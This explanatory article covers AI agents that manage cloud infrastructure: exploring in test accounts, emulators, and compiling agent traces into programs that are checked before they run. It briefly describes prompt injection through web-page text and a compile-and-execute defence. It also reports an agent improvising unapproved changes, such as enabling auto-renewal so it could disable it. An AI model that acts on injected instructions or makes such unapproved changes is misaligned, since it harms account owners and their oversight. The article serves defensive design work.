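# Turning what an AI agent has learned into a program that can be checked before it runs on infrastructure

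## The proposal, the basic terms and the example used throughout

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage and networks from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer's engineers create, change and delete virtual machines, and the networks between them, by sending instructions to the provider. They have to keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading their results, until it has finished a task.

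Agents make progress largely by trial and error, which is a poor way to manage a running system. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, June 2025) proposes that an agent first try things out in a test environment, then write what it has learned as an explicit program. That program must pass automatic checks before it changes any real infrastructure. The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs and leaves nearly every step open.

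### How engineers manage cloud resources

The lowest-level interface to the cloud is the provider's API (application programming interface), a set of web requests that create, read, update or delete a resource. Yang and colleagues compare it to the system calls of an operating system, because whatever a customer wants from the cloud has to be carried out as a sequence of these requests. Few engineers write the requests by hand, because they would have to handle authentication, rate limits, retries and slow operations themselves. Most use one of four more convenient interfaces.

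A command-line interface provides typed commands for common requests. To create a machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an engineer types `az vm create` with options such as the name and operating system. In Microsoft's *Deploy Azure Spot Virtual Machines using the Azure CLI*, the option `--priority Spot` creates a "spot" machine, which is cheaper but which Azure may take back at any time. A software library, which providers call a software development kit (SDK), offers the same operations as functions in Python, Java or Go, so an engineer can use them in loops and conditions. The web console shows resources as pages with buttons and forms. It requires no programming, but the engineer has to click through every change, often in a precise order, and each provider arranges its pages differently.

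With infrastructure-as-code, the engineer instead writes files that declare which resources should exist. A tool such as Terraform compares these files with its record of what exists and works out the operations needed. The sample declaration in Pulumi's *LinuxVirtualMachine* (2026), a documentation page for a similar tool, gives the machine's name, size, region, network interface, disk and starting image, but no steps. The weakness of this approach is that the tool's record can become inaccurate. If a colleague changes a machine through the web console, the record no longer matches the cloud. Engineers call this drift.

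Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, point to a weakness in sending operations straight to the provider and relying on it to reject the invalid ones. The rejection comes late, and the caller then has to guess from an error message whether the cause was outdated information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or somebody else's operation still in progress. An agent chooses its next action based on that message, so a wrong guess affects what it does next.

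### Traces and programs

A tool call is one operation that an agent or a program asks an outside system to perform, such as creating a virtual machine. A trace records the tool calls from one run in order, with their arguments, results and errors. It includes the names of the particular machines the agent worked on and any detours it took. If a call succeeded during the run, the trace doesn't show what to do when the same call fails.

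A symbolic program is the explicit, machine-readable procedure that comes out of exploration. Unlike knowledge in a neural network's weights or a paragraph of English, each step has a fixed meaning, so other software can analyse it. The program replaces the particular names in a trace with variables, and it can have loops and conditions as well as a sequence of steps. Some conditions are guards, which the program tests during execution to decide whether a step may run. Infrastructure-as-code files are also symbolic, but they declare an end state and leave the order of operations to the tool, whereas the program in the 2025 proposal is a plan of action.

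### Four agents on Azure

Before making the proposal, Yang and colleagues built or adapted four prototype agents, one for each interface, and had them work on Azure virtual machines. The library, command-line and infrastructure-as-code agents used Azure Copilot, an assistant Microsoft derived from GPT-4 and tuned for its cloud. The web agent used GPT-4o and worked from screenshots and a text outline of each page. Those models are several generations old, so the results are not a guide to what agents can do now.

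The three provisioning tasks were to create one machine, create three machines in one network, and connect three machines to a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic among them. The agents had eight trials at each provisioning task, with different prompts, and a trial that ran past 100 steps counted as a failure. A step was a single action, such as generating a script or clicking a button. The three update tasks were to attach a disk, switch on boot diagnostics, and change a machine from standard to spot. Five monitoring tasks asked for information such as a machine's status or its public address.

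| Agent's interface | Provisioning: success rate (steps) | Updates: success rate (steps) | Monitoring: success rate (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 0.67 (4.5) | 0.67 (2.0) | 0.80 (1.25) |
| Command line | 1.0 (1.6) | 0.67 (3.0) | 0.80 (1.0) |
| Infrastructure-as-code | 1.0 (2.0) | 0.33 (5.0) | 0.40 (2.5) |
| Web console | 0.33 (46.0) | 0.67 (20.0) | 1.0 (2.75) |

Every success rate in the table is a multiple of one third where there were three tasks and of one fifth where there were five, so the rates are probably shares of tasks rather than of trials. In that case, one task changes a provisioning or update score by 33 percentage points, and the ranking of the interfaces deserves little weight.

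The web agent could not provision three machines because each additional resource took more clicks, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, and it ran into the step limit. The infrastructure-as-code agent could not fit its record of the cloud into the model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), though Yang and colleagues expected longer windows to help. Among the agents that wrote code, many failures were caused by incorrect resource attributes or commands in an invalid order, which software can often detect without running anything.

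The change from standard to spot caused the most trouble. It requires the agent to save an image of the machine (a stored copy from which Azure can build a new one), destroy the machine and create another from the image. The library, command-line and web agents all failed when saving the image. The infrastructure-as-code agent did better because it only had to edit one attribute, and Terraform then destroyed and recreated the machine. However, Pulumi warns that its Azure provider deletes a machine's operating-system disk by default. If Terraform was set up the same way, the new spot machine would lack whatever was on the old disk. Yang and colleagues do not report whether their new machine kept the old disk's contents.

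### A larger test in 2026

A year later, *AliyunConsoleAgent* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on 278 tasks across 12 Alibaba Cloud products. The aim was to find outdated documentation, so each task was to carry out a documented procedure in the live web console. A fixed rule for each task then searched the provider's audit log for the expected operation, which is a stricter test than asking another model whether the screen looks right. The team's own model, trained for this work, succeeded in 63.52% of runs on average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best general-purpose model tested, succeeded in 65.34%, a difference small enough to be chance. With three attempts at each task, the rates rose to 75.18% and 79.86%, respectively.

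These numbers don't show progress or decline since 2025, because the provider, the tasks and the scoring all differ, and 202 of the 278 tasks came from procedures with high failure rates in production. About one run in three failed. In the largest group of failures, the procedure required a resource that the test account lacked or held in the wrong state. These failures had little to do with the agent's reasoning, although they look just like bad decisions by the agent. Rong and colleagues had already put much of their effort into this problem, using Terraform templates to create the required resources before a run and remove them afterwards. On Alibaba's virtual-server product, preparing the accounts raised the success rate from 33.81% to 84.39%.

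Training by trial and error in the real console also made the model better at improvising. When asked to disable automatic renewal on a resource where it was already off, the model switched it on first so that it could switch it off. When a documented "Batch Modify" button did not exist, it changed the instances one at a time. Both count as successes in a test account, but on production infrastructure they would be changes that nobody had approved, which is a good reason to keep the improvising agent away from it.

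### What the 2025 proposal contains

Yang and colleagues argue for separating exploration from execution mainly because cloud operations can be slow and expensive, and an agent that retries until something works multiplies both the delay and the bill. The idea follows ordinary software practice, which separates testing from production. In their example, a company asks an agent to update all the network gateways in its account. During the exploration phase, the agent creates a new gateway in a test subscription (Azure's unit of billing and access) and tries out update plans on it. It then states what it knows as symbolic rules. Together these form a "metaprogram", the paper's term for the program that the agent intends to run on the real infrastructure. Type checking, verification or testing can then give more assurance about the metaprogram. In the execution phase, which Yang and colleagues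 call exploitation, the agent carries out the actual task.

They also want to turn policies that companies now write in English, such as those on data protection, into formal specifications and check the program against them. As further safeguards, they would restrict the agent's access rights, keep detailed logs, provide a way to undo failed changes, and set alarms that return control to a human when the agent gets stuck.

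Yang and colleagues built the four agents of the case study, but they only sketch the step from exploration to a checked program. They don't name a language for the program, give a method for extracting it from an agent's runs, or report checking such a program.

The sketch also leaves unresolved a conflict between adapting a program as it runs and proving things about it beforehand. It calls for the execution phase to adapt in real time to load spikes, outages and price changes, and suggests that the agent could reuse saved workflows and adjust them to new contexts. But a proof covers only the program as it stood when the proof was made, so it no longer applies if the agent rewrites a step halfway through the job. Either the program already contains a branch for the event, or the new version has to go back through the checks while the infrastructure waits.

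In a later paper, Li and colleagues, including Yiming Qiu, a co-author of the 2025 proposal, describe CloudWeaver, a layer between agents and the provider. It checks each operation against the current resources, their dependencies and the remaining capacity before letting it through. This catches some errors that would otherwise lead to late rejections by the provider. However, CloudWeaver checks single operations as an agent submits them, not a whole program in advance. The paper leaves to future work an interface through which agents could submit plans of several steps for validation.

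### What each check can establish

The checks rely on two kinds of formal statement, contracts and specifications. A contract states what must be true before a single tool call (the precondition) and what is true after it succeeds (the postcondition). A specification states a requirement that every permitted run of the program must satisfy, such as never deleting a machine before an image of it exists.

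Type checking automatically verifies, without running the program, that each value is of a kind its use allows. It can show that the step that creates a machine receives an image rather than a network address, but not that the image is the right one.

Verification is a proof that, given the contracts, every possible run of the program satisfies the specification, including runs nobody has tried. How far this guarantee holds in the real cloud depends on how accurately the contracts describe it.

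Testing runs the program on chosen cases, in a test account or on an emulator (software that imitates the provider's interface without creating real resources), and compares the results with the expected ones. It can reveal faults that the contracts don't cover, but only in the chosen cases.

Yang and colleagues join the three with an "or". Given how differently they fail, a careful operator would want all of them.

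### Twelve machines to convert

The following example is hypothetical, with numbers small enough to follow by hand. It takes the update that three of the four agents failed in 2025 and repeats it twelve times.

A company has twelve standard virtual machines on Azure, all in one region, each with 4 virtual CPUs (a virtual CPU is a share of a physical processor). They do batch work that can stand an interruption, and the company wants to save money by converting them to spot priority. According to Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*, such machines run on Azure's unused capacity at a considerable discount, with no guarantee of availability, and Azure evicts them with 30 seconds' notice when it needs the capacity back. The company's spot quota in the region is 40 virtual CPUs, none of them in use, and the twelve machines need 48. In outline, the obvious program is short:

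```
for each machine in the list of twelve:
    image = save_image(machine)
    delete_machine(machine)
    create_spot_machine(image)
```

The loop deletes and recreates machines because Azure offers no switch from standard to spot. Microsoft's *Error messages for Azure Spot Virtual Machines and scale sets* lists an error for trying to apply a priority to a machine created without one, and the remedy is to specify the priority at creation. On Microsoft's question forum, sgrIRL (2019) asked in *Convert existing VM to azure-spot* whether an existing machine could be converted, and a Microsoft employee answered that customers can set the spot option only when they create the machine. Scacchi (2021) asked about the opposite change in *How to change Spot instance to Pay as you go instance*, and another employee replied that it would mean deleting the machine. The forum answers are old, but they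 are consistent with the error list and with Yang and colleagues' 2025 account.

There is stronger evidence for the separate quota. Under Microsoft's rules for virtual CPUs, standard machines count against both a regional total and a limit for their hardware family. Spot machines count against a separate limit that covers all families, and Azure refuses to deploy a spot machine that would exceed it. Deleting a standard machine therefore frees no room for a spot machine. Evicting a spot machine doesn't necessarily free room either, because the default policy is to stop the machine without deleting it, and Microsoft still counts stopped machines against the quota.

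Saving the image, one of the three steps, has its own conditions. Azure images can be generalized, with the original machine's accounts and security information removed, or specialized, which requires no such preparation. Microsoft's *Create a legacy managed image of a generalized VM in Azure* describes an older format that accepts only generalized machines and excludes any that use Trusted Launch, a security feature. Generalizing a machine is irreversible, and the machine cannot restart afterwards. Microsoft therefore advises customers who need the original to copy its disk, build a second machine from the copy and generalize that one. An agent that responds to an error about a production machine not being generalized by generalizing it would take that machine out of service before reaching the deletion step. Yang and colleagues do not explain what stopped their agents at this point, but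 these conditions could plausibly have done so.

Users who answered sgrIRL rebuilt their machines without an image, using the existing disk or a snapshot of it. The example uses an image because the 2025 case study did. It doesn't specify which kind of image to save, so the agent would have to find that out on a machine that nobody needs.

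## Exploring in a test environment and keeping a usable record

While exploring, the agent needs a test environment where it can create and delete machines without disrupting anyone's work. The choice of environment affects the finished program, because the agent can't learn about limits or delays that the environment lacks.

### A separate account with real resources

If the agent explores in a test subscription, as the 2025 proposal suggests, it gets Azure's real error messages. It also has to wait while machines start, and Azure rejects requests if the agent sends too many (throttling). These experiments cost money, though Yang and colleagues give no prices. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues write in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (2025) that both the price and the wait can rise further for resources in high demand.

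A test subscription still differs from the production account. It has its own quotas, and it starts out empty, so somebody has to fill it with machines, disks and addresses like those in production. Rong and colleagues' results on Alibaba Cloud show how much depends on that preparation. Nobody else is working on the test resources, so the agent is also unlikely to discover that Azure can reject one of two simultaneous changes.

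### Emulators written by hand

When a program requests a virtual machine from an emulator, the emulator only stores a name, a status and a location, and responds as if the machine existed. Tests are therefore fast and incur no cloud charges. According to *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, by Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, developers usually test offline on an emulator, then online against the real service. The drawback is that an emulator doesn't reproduce the minutes a real machine can take to start, and it enforces a quota only if its developers programmed one.

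Those developers also have a lot to imitate. Amazon's cloud has over 240 services. LocalStack, which Bhatnagar and colleagues call the most advanced emulator, partly covers 95 of them after ten years of work by more than 800 contributors. Bhatnagar and colleagues also counted the operations that Moto, the emulator LocalStack builds on, covers for four services. It covered 177 of 571 operations for virtual machines and related resources, 39 of 57 for a database service, 15 of 58 for a container service and 5 of 45 for a network firewall, or about 32% overall (236 of 731).

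A wrong answer can do more damage than a missing operation because it is harder to notice and the agent will treat it as correct. For example, LocalStack lets a customer delete a private network that still has an internet gateway attached, whereas Amazon rejects the request with a dependency error. An agent that explored on LocalStack would conclude that it doesn't need to remove the gateway first, and its program would fail on the real cloud.

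None of the best-known emulators would help with the twelve machines. LocalStack and Moto, as Bhatnagar and colleagues examined them, imitate Amazon's cloud, and Azurite imitates only Azure's storage.

### Emulators learned from documentation or traffic

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model write the emulator from the provider's documentation. The model makes many mistakes when it writes ordinary code, so they have it describe each resource in a small formal language instead. Each description is a state machine that lists the resource's attributes and the operations that can change them. The language's four basic steps are reading an attribute, writing one, asserting that a condition holds, and calling an operation on another resource.

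One example is a public network address. The operation that attaches it to a network interface asserts that both are in the same region, then calls the interface's own attach operation and stores the link. The operation that destroys the address asserts that no interface is attached. Engineers build an interpreter only once, and it executes these descriptions and returns an error when an assertion fails. Further checks catch descriptions that make no sense, such as a read operation that changes something.

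To measure accuracy, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran twelve traces on their prototype and compared its responses with Amazon's. The prototype matched on all four traces that created resources, all four that updated them, and three of four that tested obscure rules. When the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote an emulator directly as code, that emulator matched on three of the twelve. Among other errors, it accepted a subnet smaller than Amazon allows. The prototype covered all 45 firewall operations.

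Twelve traces are too few to establish how often the prototype is right, and the team chose them. Still, the comparison suggests the formal language helps, since both emulators came from the same model and documentation. Bhatnagar and colleagues report "comparable accuracy" on Azure but give no figures.

Documentation is sometimes wrong or incomplete, so Bhatnagar and colleagues propose running the same traces on the emulator and the real cloud, and having the model correct the emulator wherever the two differ. They don't claim this would find every difference, and the results above predate any such correction. The language also has no basic step for the passage of time or for simultaneous calls, so slow starts and throttling would be hard to express in it.

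A service can also be emulated from recorded traffic. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (Hossain, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a model of a service from past requests and responses, without knowing how the service works inside. It reports responses up to 50% more accurate than those of earlier methods. Its main example is a staff directory, which is much simpler than a cloud provider. A model built this way also depends on what happened during the recording. If no request exceeded the quota, the traffic contains no example of the service refusing one for that reason.

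### Generated training environments

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding successful attempts, needs many tasks that software can score. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) generates such tasks automatically, along with an environment and a scoring method for each. It also describes a version for cloud operations that runs on an emulator of Amazon's services. One file defines every resource and its intended condition, and AutoGym uses it to create each resource after those it depends on.

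This version imitates some of the behaviour of a real cloud. Long results arrive in pages, some requests fail temporarily because of throttling, and a change may take time to show up in later reads. Noronha and colleagues haven't yet evaluated it. They derive the correct answers from the same file that defines the resources, which makes scoring convenient but provides no evidence that the answers or the environment match Amazon's cloud. In their sample task, an agent checks whether four databases keep backups for at least seven days, which involves no changes to the resources.

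In their results on office tasks, 57% of the 350 generated tasks at first appeared hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and 39% of those were hard. Part of the original difficulty had come from faults in the environments, the reference answers or the scoring. An agent exploring a faulty environment could easily record such a fault as a fact about the cloud.

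| Environment | Cost and speed | Measured fidelity | Quotas, delays, throttling and simultaneous changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test subscription | Provider's normal prices and waiting times | Real provider, so no imitation to measure | Real, but quotas may differ from production and simultaneous changes are rare |
| Hand-written emulator | Fast, no cloud charges | Moto covers 236 of 731 operations in four services | Only what the developers programmed |
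| Emulator learned from documentation | A couple of minutes to generate a simple example | Matched Amazon on 11 of 12 traces | No basic step for time or simultaneous calls |
| Emulator learned from traffic | Replies in a fraction of a millisecond | Up to 50% more accurate than earlier methods | Limited to what the recorded traffic contains |
| AutoGym's cloud version | AutoGym tasks generally cost $2–8 and take about 16 minutes each to generate | Not yet evaluated | Imitates throttling and delayed updates |

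A test subscription is the sensible choice for the twelve machines. The job needs only a few small machines for a short time, and the quota is too important to check against an imitation.

### Testing the isolation

A test environment accepts the same calls as production. Often only the credentials and network address differ, so one wrong setting can send calls to the real account. Gaps in emulators make this more likely. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that developers end up with brittle setups that send some calls to the emulator and others to the real cloud. The operator of such a setup can't simply block all outside traffic.

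Telling the agent to stay inside the test account is not enough. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automating engineering software, argues that control requires a check that can refuse an action, rather than an instruction to be careful. The operator should also confirm that the check works before exploration begins. One way is to put a decoy machine in the production account and try to read, change and delete it with the agent's credentials. Every attempt should fail. The operator should then try to reach the production network from the computer the agent runs on. That attempt should also fail. Both tests should be repeated whenever the credentials or network settings change.

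### What the record must contain

A trace consists of arguments, outputs and errors. The log also needs to include the user's original request and the state of the affected resources before and after each call.

Outputs are easy to leave out of the log because the list of calls looks complete without them. Suppose the log shows that the agent saved an image of a machine and then created a spot machine from `image-2`. If the log also shows that the first call returned `image-2`, software can infer that the second call depends on the first. Without that output, `image-2` could just as well be a fixed name that the agent found in the documentation. A program that treated it as fixed would build all twelve new machines from the same image.

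Outputs also contain evidence about the state of the service. In the directory traffic that Hossain and colleagues analyse, a request to delete the entry for Judith first returns "Not Found". After another request adds Judith, the same deletion succeeds. A log of requests alone would contain two identical deletions, with no sign that the first had failed. If an agent's work were logged this way, nobody could tell a necessary step from a failed attempt that the agent later repeated.

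The user's request shows which details were requirements and which the agent chose for itself. The program must keep a machine's address if the user asked for that, but it may not need to if the agent merely happened to reuse the address. The request can also reveal a misunderstanding. For example, Yang and colleagues point out that users may wrongly expect Azure to convert a machine to spot while it keeps running.

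The interface also affects the quality of the log. Yang and colleagues found that command lines, libraries and infrastructure-as-code tools gave their agents precise return codes and error logs, while errors on web pages were harder to interpret. An agent that explores through the command line therefore tends to leave a better record than one that clicks through the console. Some outputs contain passwords or access keys. The logging software should replace each secret with a placeholder, and use the same one whenever that secret appears, so that calls sharing a secret can still be linked.

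### A run without errors can still miss its goal

An error-free call shows only that the provider accepted it. When GURU, a system built by Grosvenor and colleagues, explored ParaView, a program for visualising scientific data, several attempts ran without errors but did not achieve the requested goal. The researchers therefore never count a run as a success just because it produced no errors. Each exploration record contains the goal, the actions the agent tried, and the state of the application before and after.

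A failed attempt may still be worth keeping. If the agent tried to do one thing and did another, the record can serve as an example of what it actually did, provided the new label covers exactly the actions that produced the result. For instance, a run that was supposed to keep a machine's address but lost it is still a valid record of how to create a spot machine.

One GURU exploration run on 1,024 nodes of a supercomputer raised the number of known ParaView states from 1,261 to 17,823. This count measures how much of the interface the system had seen but doesn't show how many goals it could achieve. In a separate test, success at controlling ParaView rose from 55% to 75% when the agents could look up stored knowledge and had extra training for their roles. Of the 64 packages of source material for that knowledge, 63 were manuals, videos and programming references, so the gain provides little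 evidence about the value of exploration records.

In the cloud, the agent can check the result by reading the resources again with separate calls and comparing them with the request. After converting a machine to spot, for example, it should confirm that the new machine has spot priority, is running, and has the right address and disks. Changes don't always appear at once, so it may have to repeat the reads. It should also read the actual setting rather than a label. In AutoGym's backup task, one database has a tag giving a target of 30 days, but its setting is 7.

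Checking that the settings are correct doesn't verify the contents of a disk. A simple test is to put a small marker file on the old machine and look for it on the new one. The agent should also read some resources that it had no reason to change, in case the run changed them by accident.

### Three runs for the twelve machines

Before anyone relies on the obvious program for the conversion, the agent should try at least four variants:

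- A machine with a data disk, meaning a second disk separate from the one that holds the operating system. The agent needs to find out whether the image includes it, whether it survives the deletion, and how to attach it to the new machine.
- A machine with a fixed address, which other systems may use to reach it.
- A failed image capture, to see what state the machine is in afterwards.
- An exhausted spot quota, to see at which step Azure refuses.

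Suppose the agent tries only the last three. The traces below are invented and use simplified calls. Each machine has 4 virtual CPUs, and the test subscription has a spot quota of 4, enough for one machine.

In the first run, the agent asks for a generalized image of a machine that nobody has prepared for one:

```
Request: convert test-1 to spot

read_machine(test-1)
    -> standard, running, no fixed address, no data disk
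save_image(test-1, kind=generalized)
    -> ERROR: machine is not generalized
read_machine(test-1)
    -> standard, running, no fixed address, no data disk
```

The agent stops there, and the second read confirms that the machine is unharmed. For the second run it switches to a specialized image:

```
Request: convert test-2 to spot and keep its address

read_machine(test-2)
    -> standard, running, fixed address addr-2, no data disk
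save_image(test-2, kind=specialized)
    -> image-2
delete_machine(test-2)
    -> done
create_spot_machine(image-2)
    -> spot-2
read_machine(spot-2)
    -> spot, running, address addr-9, no data disk
assign_address(spot-2, addr-2)
    -> done
read_machine(spot-2)
    -> spot, running, fixed address addr-2, no data disk
```

Every call in this run succeeded, yet after the fourth one the new machine had the wrong address. The agent noticed only because it read the machine again. The new machine now occupies the whole spot quota, so the agent can use the third run to see what a refusal looks like:

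```
Request: convert test-3 to spot

read_spot_quota()
    -> limit 4, used 4
read_machine(test-3)
    -> standard, running, no fixed address, no data disk
save_image(test-3, kind=specialized)
    -> image-3
delete_machine(test-3)
    -> done
create_spot_machine(image-3)
    -> ERROR: spot quota exceeded (limit 4, used 4, requested 4)
read_machine(test-3)
    -> ERROR: not found
```

The refusal comes after the machine has been deleted, so the company is left with only an image. In production, with a quota of 40 virtual CPUs, the first ten conversions would succeed and the eleventh would fail in the same way. An emulator without quotas would have converted all twelve machines.

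All three traces record "no data disk" for every machine, so they contain no evidence of how taking the image, deleting the old machine or creating the new one would affect a data disk or its data. If any of the twelve production machines has a data disk, a program based on these traces has no step for handling it.

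## Turning recorded runs into a procedure

Each of the three traces covers a single test machine, but the program has to work on twelve others and handle any calls that fail. The program's form partly determines how well it can do this and how easily software can check it.

### Three forms of program

A script is a list of calls in a fixed order, perhaps inside a loop, like the obvious program for the twelve machines. It is easy to check because it has few paths. For example, software can confirm that `save_image` comes before the step that uses the image. However, a plain script has no alternative step to run when a call fails. An engineer who writes the script in Python can add conditions and express almost any procedure, but no checker can answer every question about arbitrary Python code.

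A state machine lists the situations a job can be in, the actions that lead from one to another, and the conditions that must hold before each action. One conversion has at least four states: the standard machine is running, it is running and has an image, only the image is left, and the spot machine is running. Writing these down forces the author to decide what happens if Azure refuses to create the spot machine after the deletion. A checker can also follow every path and look for one that deletes a machine without an image. The number of combined states can grow quickly when conversions run at the same time. With four states each, twelve simultaneous conversions have 4^12 combinations, about 16.8 million, compared with 37 if they run one after another.

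An infrastructure-as-code file would declare that the twelve machines should have spot priority. This is less work, as it was for the infrastructure-as-code agent in the 2025 case study, and software can check the declared values without considering the order of steps. But Terraform and its Azure plug-in determine that order, and the file has no natural way to require a particular one, such as saving an image before deleting the machine.

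Software can also derive such files from recorded calls. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) describes NSync, which handles drift by reading the log of calls to the provider, using a language model to infer the intended change, and editing the files to match. It can't test its edits on the live infrastructure. If the company manages its twelve machines with Terraform, it will need a step like this after the conversion, because a program that calls Azure directly leaves the files out of date.

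The main danger in the conversion is putting steps in the wrong order, so the example uses a script with guards and a loop over a fixed list. This is a state machine in more familiar notation, and a checker can still follow all of its paths.

### Fixing the steps in advance

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that use websites, gives a security reason for writing the whole program before it runs. Most of these agents use the standard ReAct loop, choosing each action after reading the latest page. Web pages contain text from strangers, such as product reviews. If a review contains instructions aimed at the model, an attack called prompt injection, the model reads them just before choosing its next action, often while logged in as the user.

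Under the alternative, compile-and-execute, a language model writes a program from the user's request and a description of the site's operations, without seeing any content from the site. Ordinary software then runs the program. Text from the site can supply a value or determine which existing branch runs, but it can't add a call. When the program has to interpret text, it uses a separate model that has no tools and must return a value of a declared type.

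This limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent every attack. Suppose a program approves a code change if a model judges it valid. An attacker could trick the model into judging a bad change valid, and the program would approve it. But the attacker could not make the program delete the repository unless the program already contained that step.

A cloud account probably holds less text from strangers than a shopping site does, but machine names, tags and log lines can still come from people the operator has no reason to trust. If such text gets into the traces, it can influence the program before its steps are final. Piet and colleagues see a similar risk in their design, where a model may read live pages while writing the code for a site's operations. They want engineers to write that code by hand or validate it before use. A simple precaution in the cloud is to fill the test account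 only with resources the operator created.

To estimate how many tasks suit compile-and-execute, six annotators went through the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They judged that a program written in advance could handle all of them, and that for 699 (81%) the program would not need a language model while running. But nobody ran such programs, and the annotators assumed that every site offers a complete and reliable set of operations. The actual programming interface of WebArena's discussion forum supports only 33% of its 129 tasks. Missing operations are less of an obstacle for infrastructure, because cloud providers already offer named operations for most of what their customers do. There are exceptions, such as Azure's service-health dashboard, which Yang and colleagues found was available only in the web console.

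The main drawback of compile-and-execute is its limited flexibility. Suppose a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description lacks the word "tracker". A ReAct agent can try a shorter query, but a fixed program can do so only if its author included that fallback. Piet and colleagues accept that ReAct works better for sites that change often, tasks that require exploration, and jobs that span many sites.

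When a fixed program meets an unforeseen failure, they would have it stop and report the error, or have the compiler write a new version using only trusted information such as an error code. They would return to the ReAct loop only with the user's consent and with reduced access. For the twelve machines, stopping is safe before a deletion but leaves a machine missing after one, so the program should check for likely failures before it deletes anything.

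### Earlier ways of reusing past runs

The idea of saving what an agent has learned predates the 2025 proposal. Yang and colleagues cite Voyager (2023), a game-playing agent that builds a library of skills in code, and Agent Workflow Memory (2024), which extracts recurring routines from past runs. Li notes in *PreAct* (2026) that Voyager tests new skills before adding them to the library.

Both systems save the model from solving every problem from scratch, but the model still decides what to do as the task proceeds. In Voyager, it chooses which skill to call. In Agent Workflow Memory, it uses the routines as guidance and picks each action after looking at the current page. As a result, nobody can check the full sequence of calls before the task starts.

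### From several runs to one workflow

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a way to make most of those decisions before the program runs. Its compiler is a language model that follows written instructions to turn several traces of the same kind of task into one workflow.

The compiler begins by grouping traces by intent, meaning what the user wanted done. It converts each request and the agent's actions into a list of numbers and groups traces with similar numbers. It errs toward groups that are too small, because splitting one task into two groups only produces two valid workflows, while mixing two tasks in one group can produce a wrong one. It skips any group with fewer than three separate runs. The grouping step has the weakest support, because El Yadouni and Li could not reproduce their published grouping from the data they released.

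Next, the compiler removes calls that were only part of the agent's search for a solution. It distinguishes retries from necessary repetition by comparing arguments. If the agent repeats a call with small corrections until it works, the compiler keeps only the last one. If the agent searches for seven different songs, the compiler keeps all seven searches. It turns repeated calls that differ only in page number into a loop. It drops lookups whose results are never used later, and it keeps any call whose purpose is unclear.

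The compiler then works out which calls depend on which. It records a firm dependency only when an argument contains a value that could have come from just one earlier call, and not from the user's request, fixed settings, default values or the result of any other earlier call. The order of the calls is not enough, since the agent may have done two unrelated things in sequence. For each dependency, the compiler records the value, its presumed source and the alternatives it excluded, so a reviewer can retrace the reasoning. If another source remains plausible, it marks the dependency as "suspected" and imposes no order on the two calls.

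It also classifies the origin of every argument. A value may be a constant, an input from the user, a copy of an earlier result or a value computed from one. Otherwise, the workflow leaves the choice to a language model at run time. This classification prevents some subtle errors, such as treating an access token as a constant because it looks the same throughout a run. The token can expire, so the workflow must copy it from a fresh login.

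Finally, the compiler writes the workflow, and software checks its structure, for example by confirming that every variable has a value before it is used. If the traces leave an irreversible action ambiguous, the compiler produces no workflow. It is also not allowed to leave that decision to a model at run time, because the model would have less evidence than the compiler.

### How well the extraction works

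El Yadouni and Li tested the dependency rule on T1, a set of artificial travel conversations whose correct dependencies they could compute. They wrote a simplified version of the rule as ordinary code, since running a language model on all 3,350 conversations would have cost too much. This code found 94.3% of the 15,775 real dependencies (recall), and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were correct (precision).

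The simplified rule scored 0.936 on F1, which combines precision and recall. A simpler baseline, which treats every pair of consecutive calls as dependent, scored 0.711. The rule had an advantage, though, because it used information about where the same value appeared in several calls, while the baseline used only the order of the calls.

The result is weaker evidence for the principle of excluding alternatives than it seems, because it depended mostly on the code guessing that each value came from the most recent possible call. The test data hid the outputs of the calls, and on average 8.2 earlier calls remained possible sources for each value. When the code picked one of these at random instead of the most recent, precision fell to 0.403. When it reported a dependency only if a single candidate remained, everything it reported was correct, but it found just 7.1% of the real dependencies.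 A log that includes outputs makes guessing unnecessary in many cases.

For complete workflows, El Yadouni and Li used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. One task was to request money through Venmo, a payment app. Across three recorded runs, the agent made 34 calls. The compiled workflow needed 11, assuming the user was already logged in.

They then tested the workflow by withholding each of the three runs in turn. They allowed only the ways of finding the recipient that appeared in the other two runs, and applied the benchmark's seven tests to the result. The workflow passed all seven tests in two cases but only one in the third, for a total of 15 out of 21. In the third case, the recipient was missing from the Venmo friend list, and the agent hadn't searched the phone's contacts in either of the other runs. The workflow correctly stopped without requesting money from anyone.

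No software existed to run the workflows, so for this test El Yadouni and Li copied the steps into calls by hand. They also wrote their own rules for reading the recipient and other details from the request, so the score measures their code as well as the compiler's output. The workflow still leaves a language model to choose between the friend list and the phone's contacts, which is uncomfortable for a payment request, and a human reviewer would need to notice it.

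The other task was to apply the songs on a to-do list to a Spotify playlist. The agent had read the instructions for both adding and removing songs, and the log used a single name for viewing the playlist, adding to it and removing from it. The traces therefore didn't show which change the user wanted, and the compiler refused to produce a workflow. The refusal was correct, but it might have been unnecessary if the log had kept the exact name of each operation, which would have shown whether songs were being added or removed.

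El Yadouni and Li compiled only these two of AppWorld's 56 recurring tasks, so nobody knows how often the compiler would refuse, or how often its workflows would be correct. The Venmo runs had used two ways of finding a recipient, and El Yadouni and Li first concluded that both were necessary. They withdrew that conclusion after trying each one separately, because searching the phone's contacts worked in all three cases. Traces record only the path the agent took, so they can't be used to tell whether another would have worked.

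The same is true of the twelve machines. The three traces show that a specialized image can work, but not whether rebuilding a machine from its existing disk would be safer or faster.

### Testing a program by running it again

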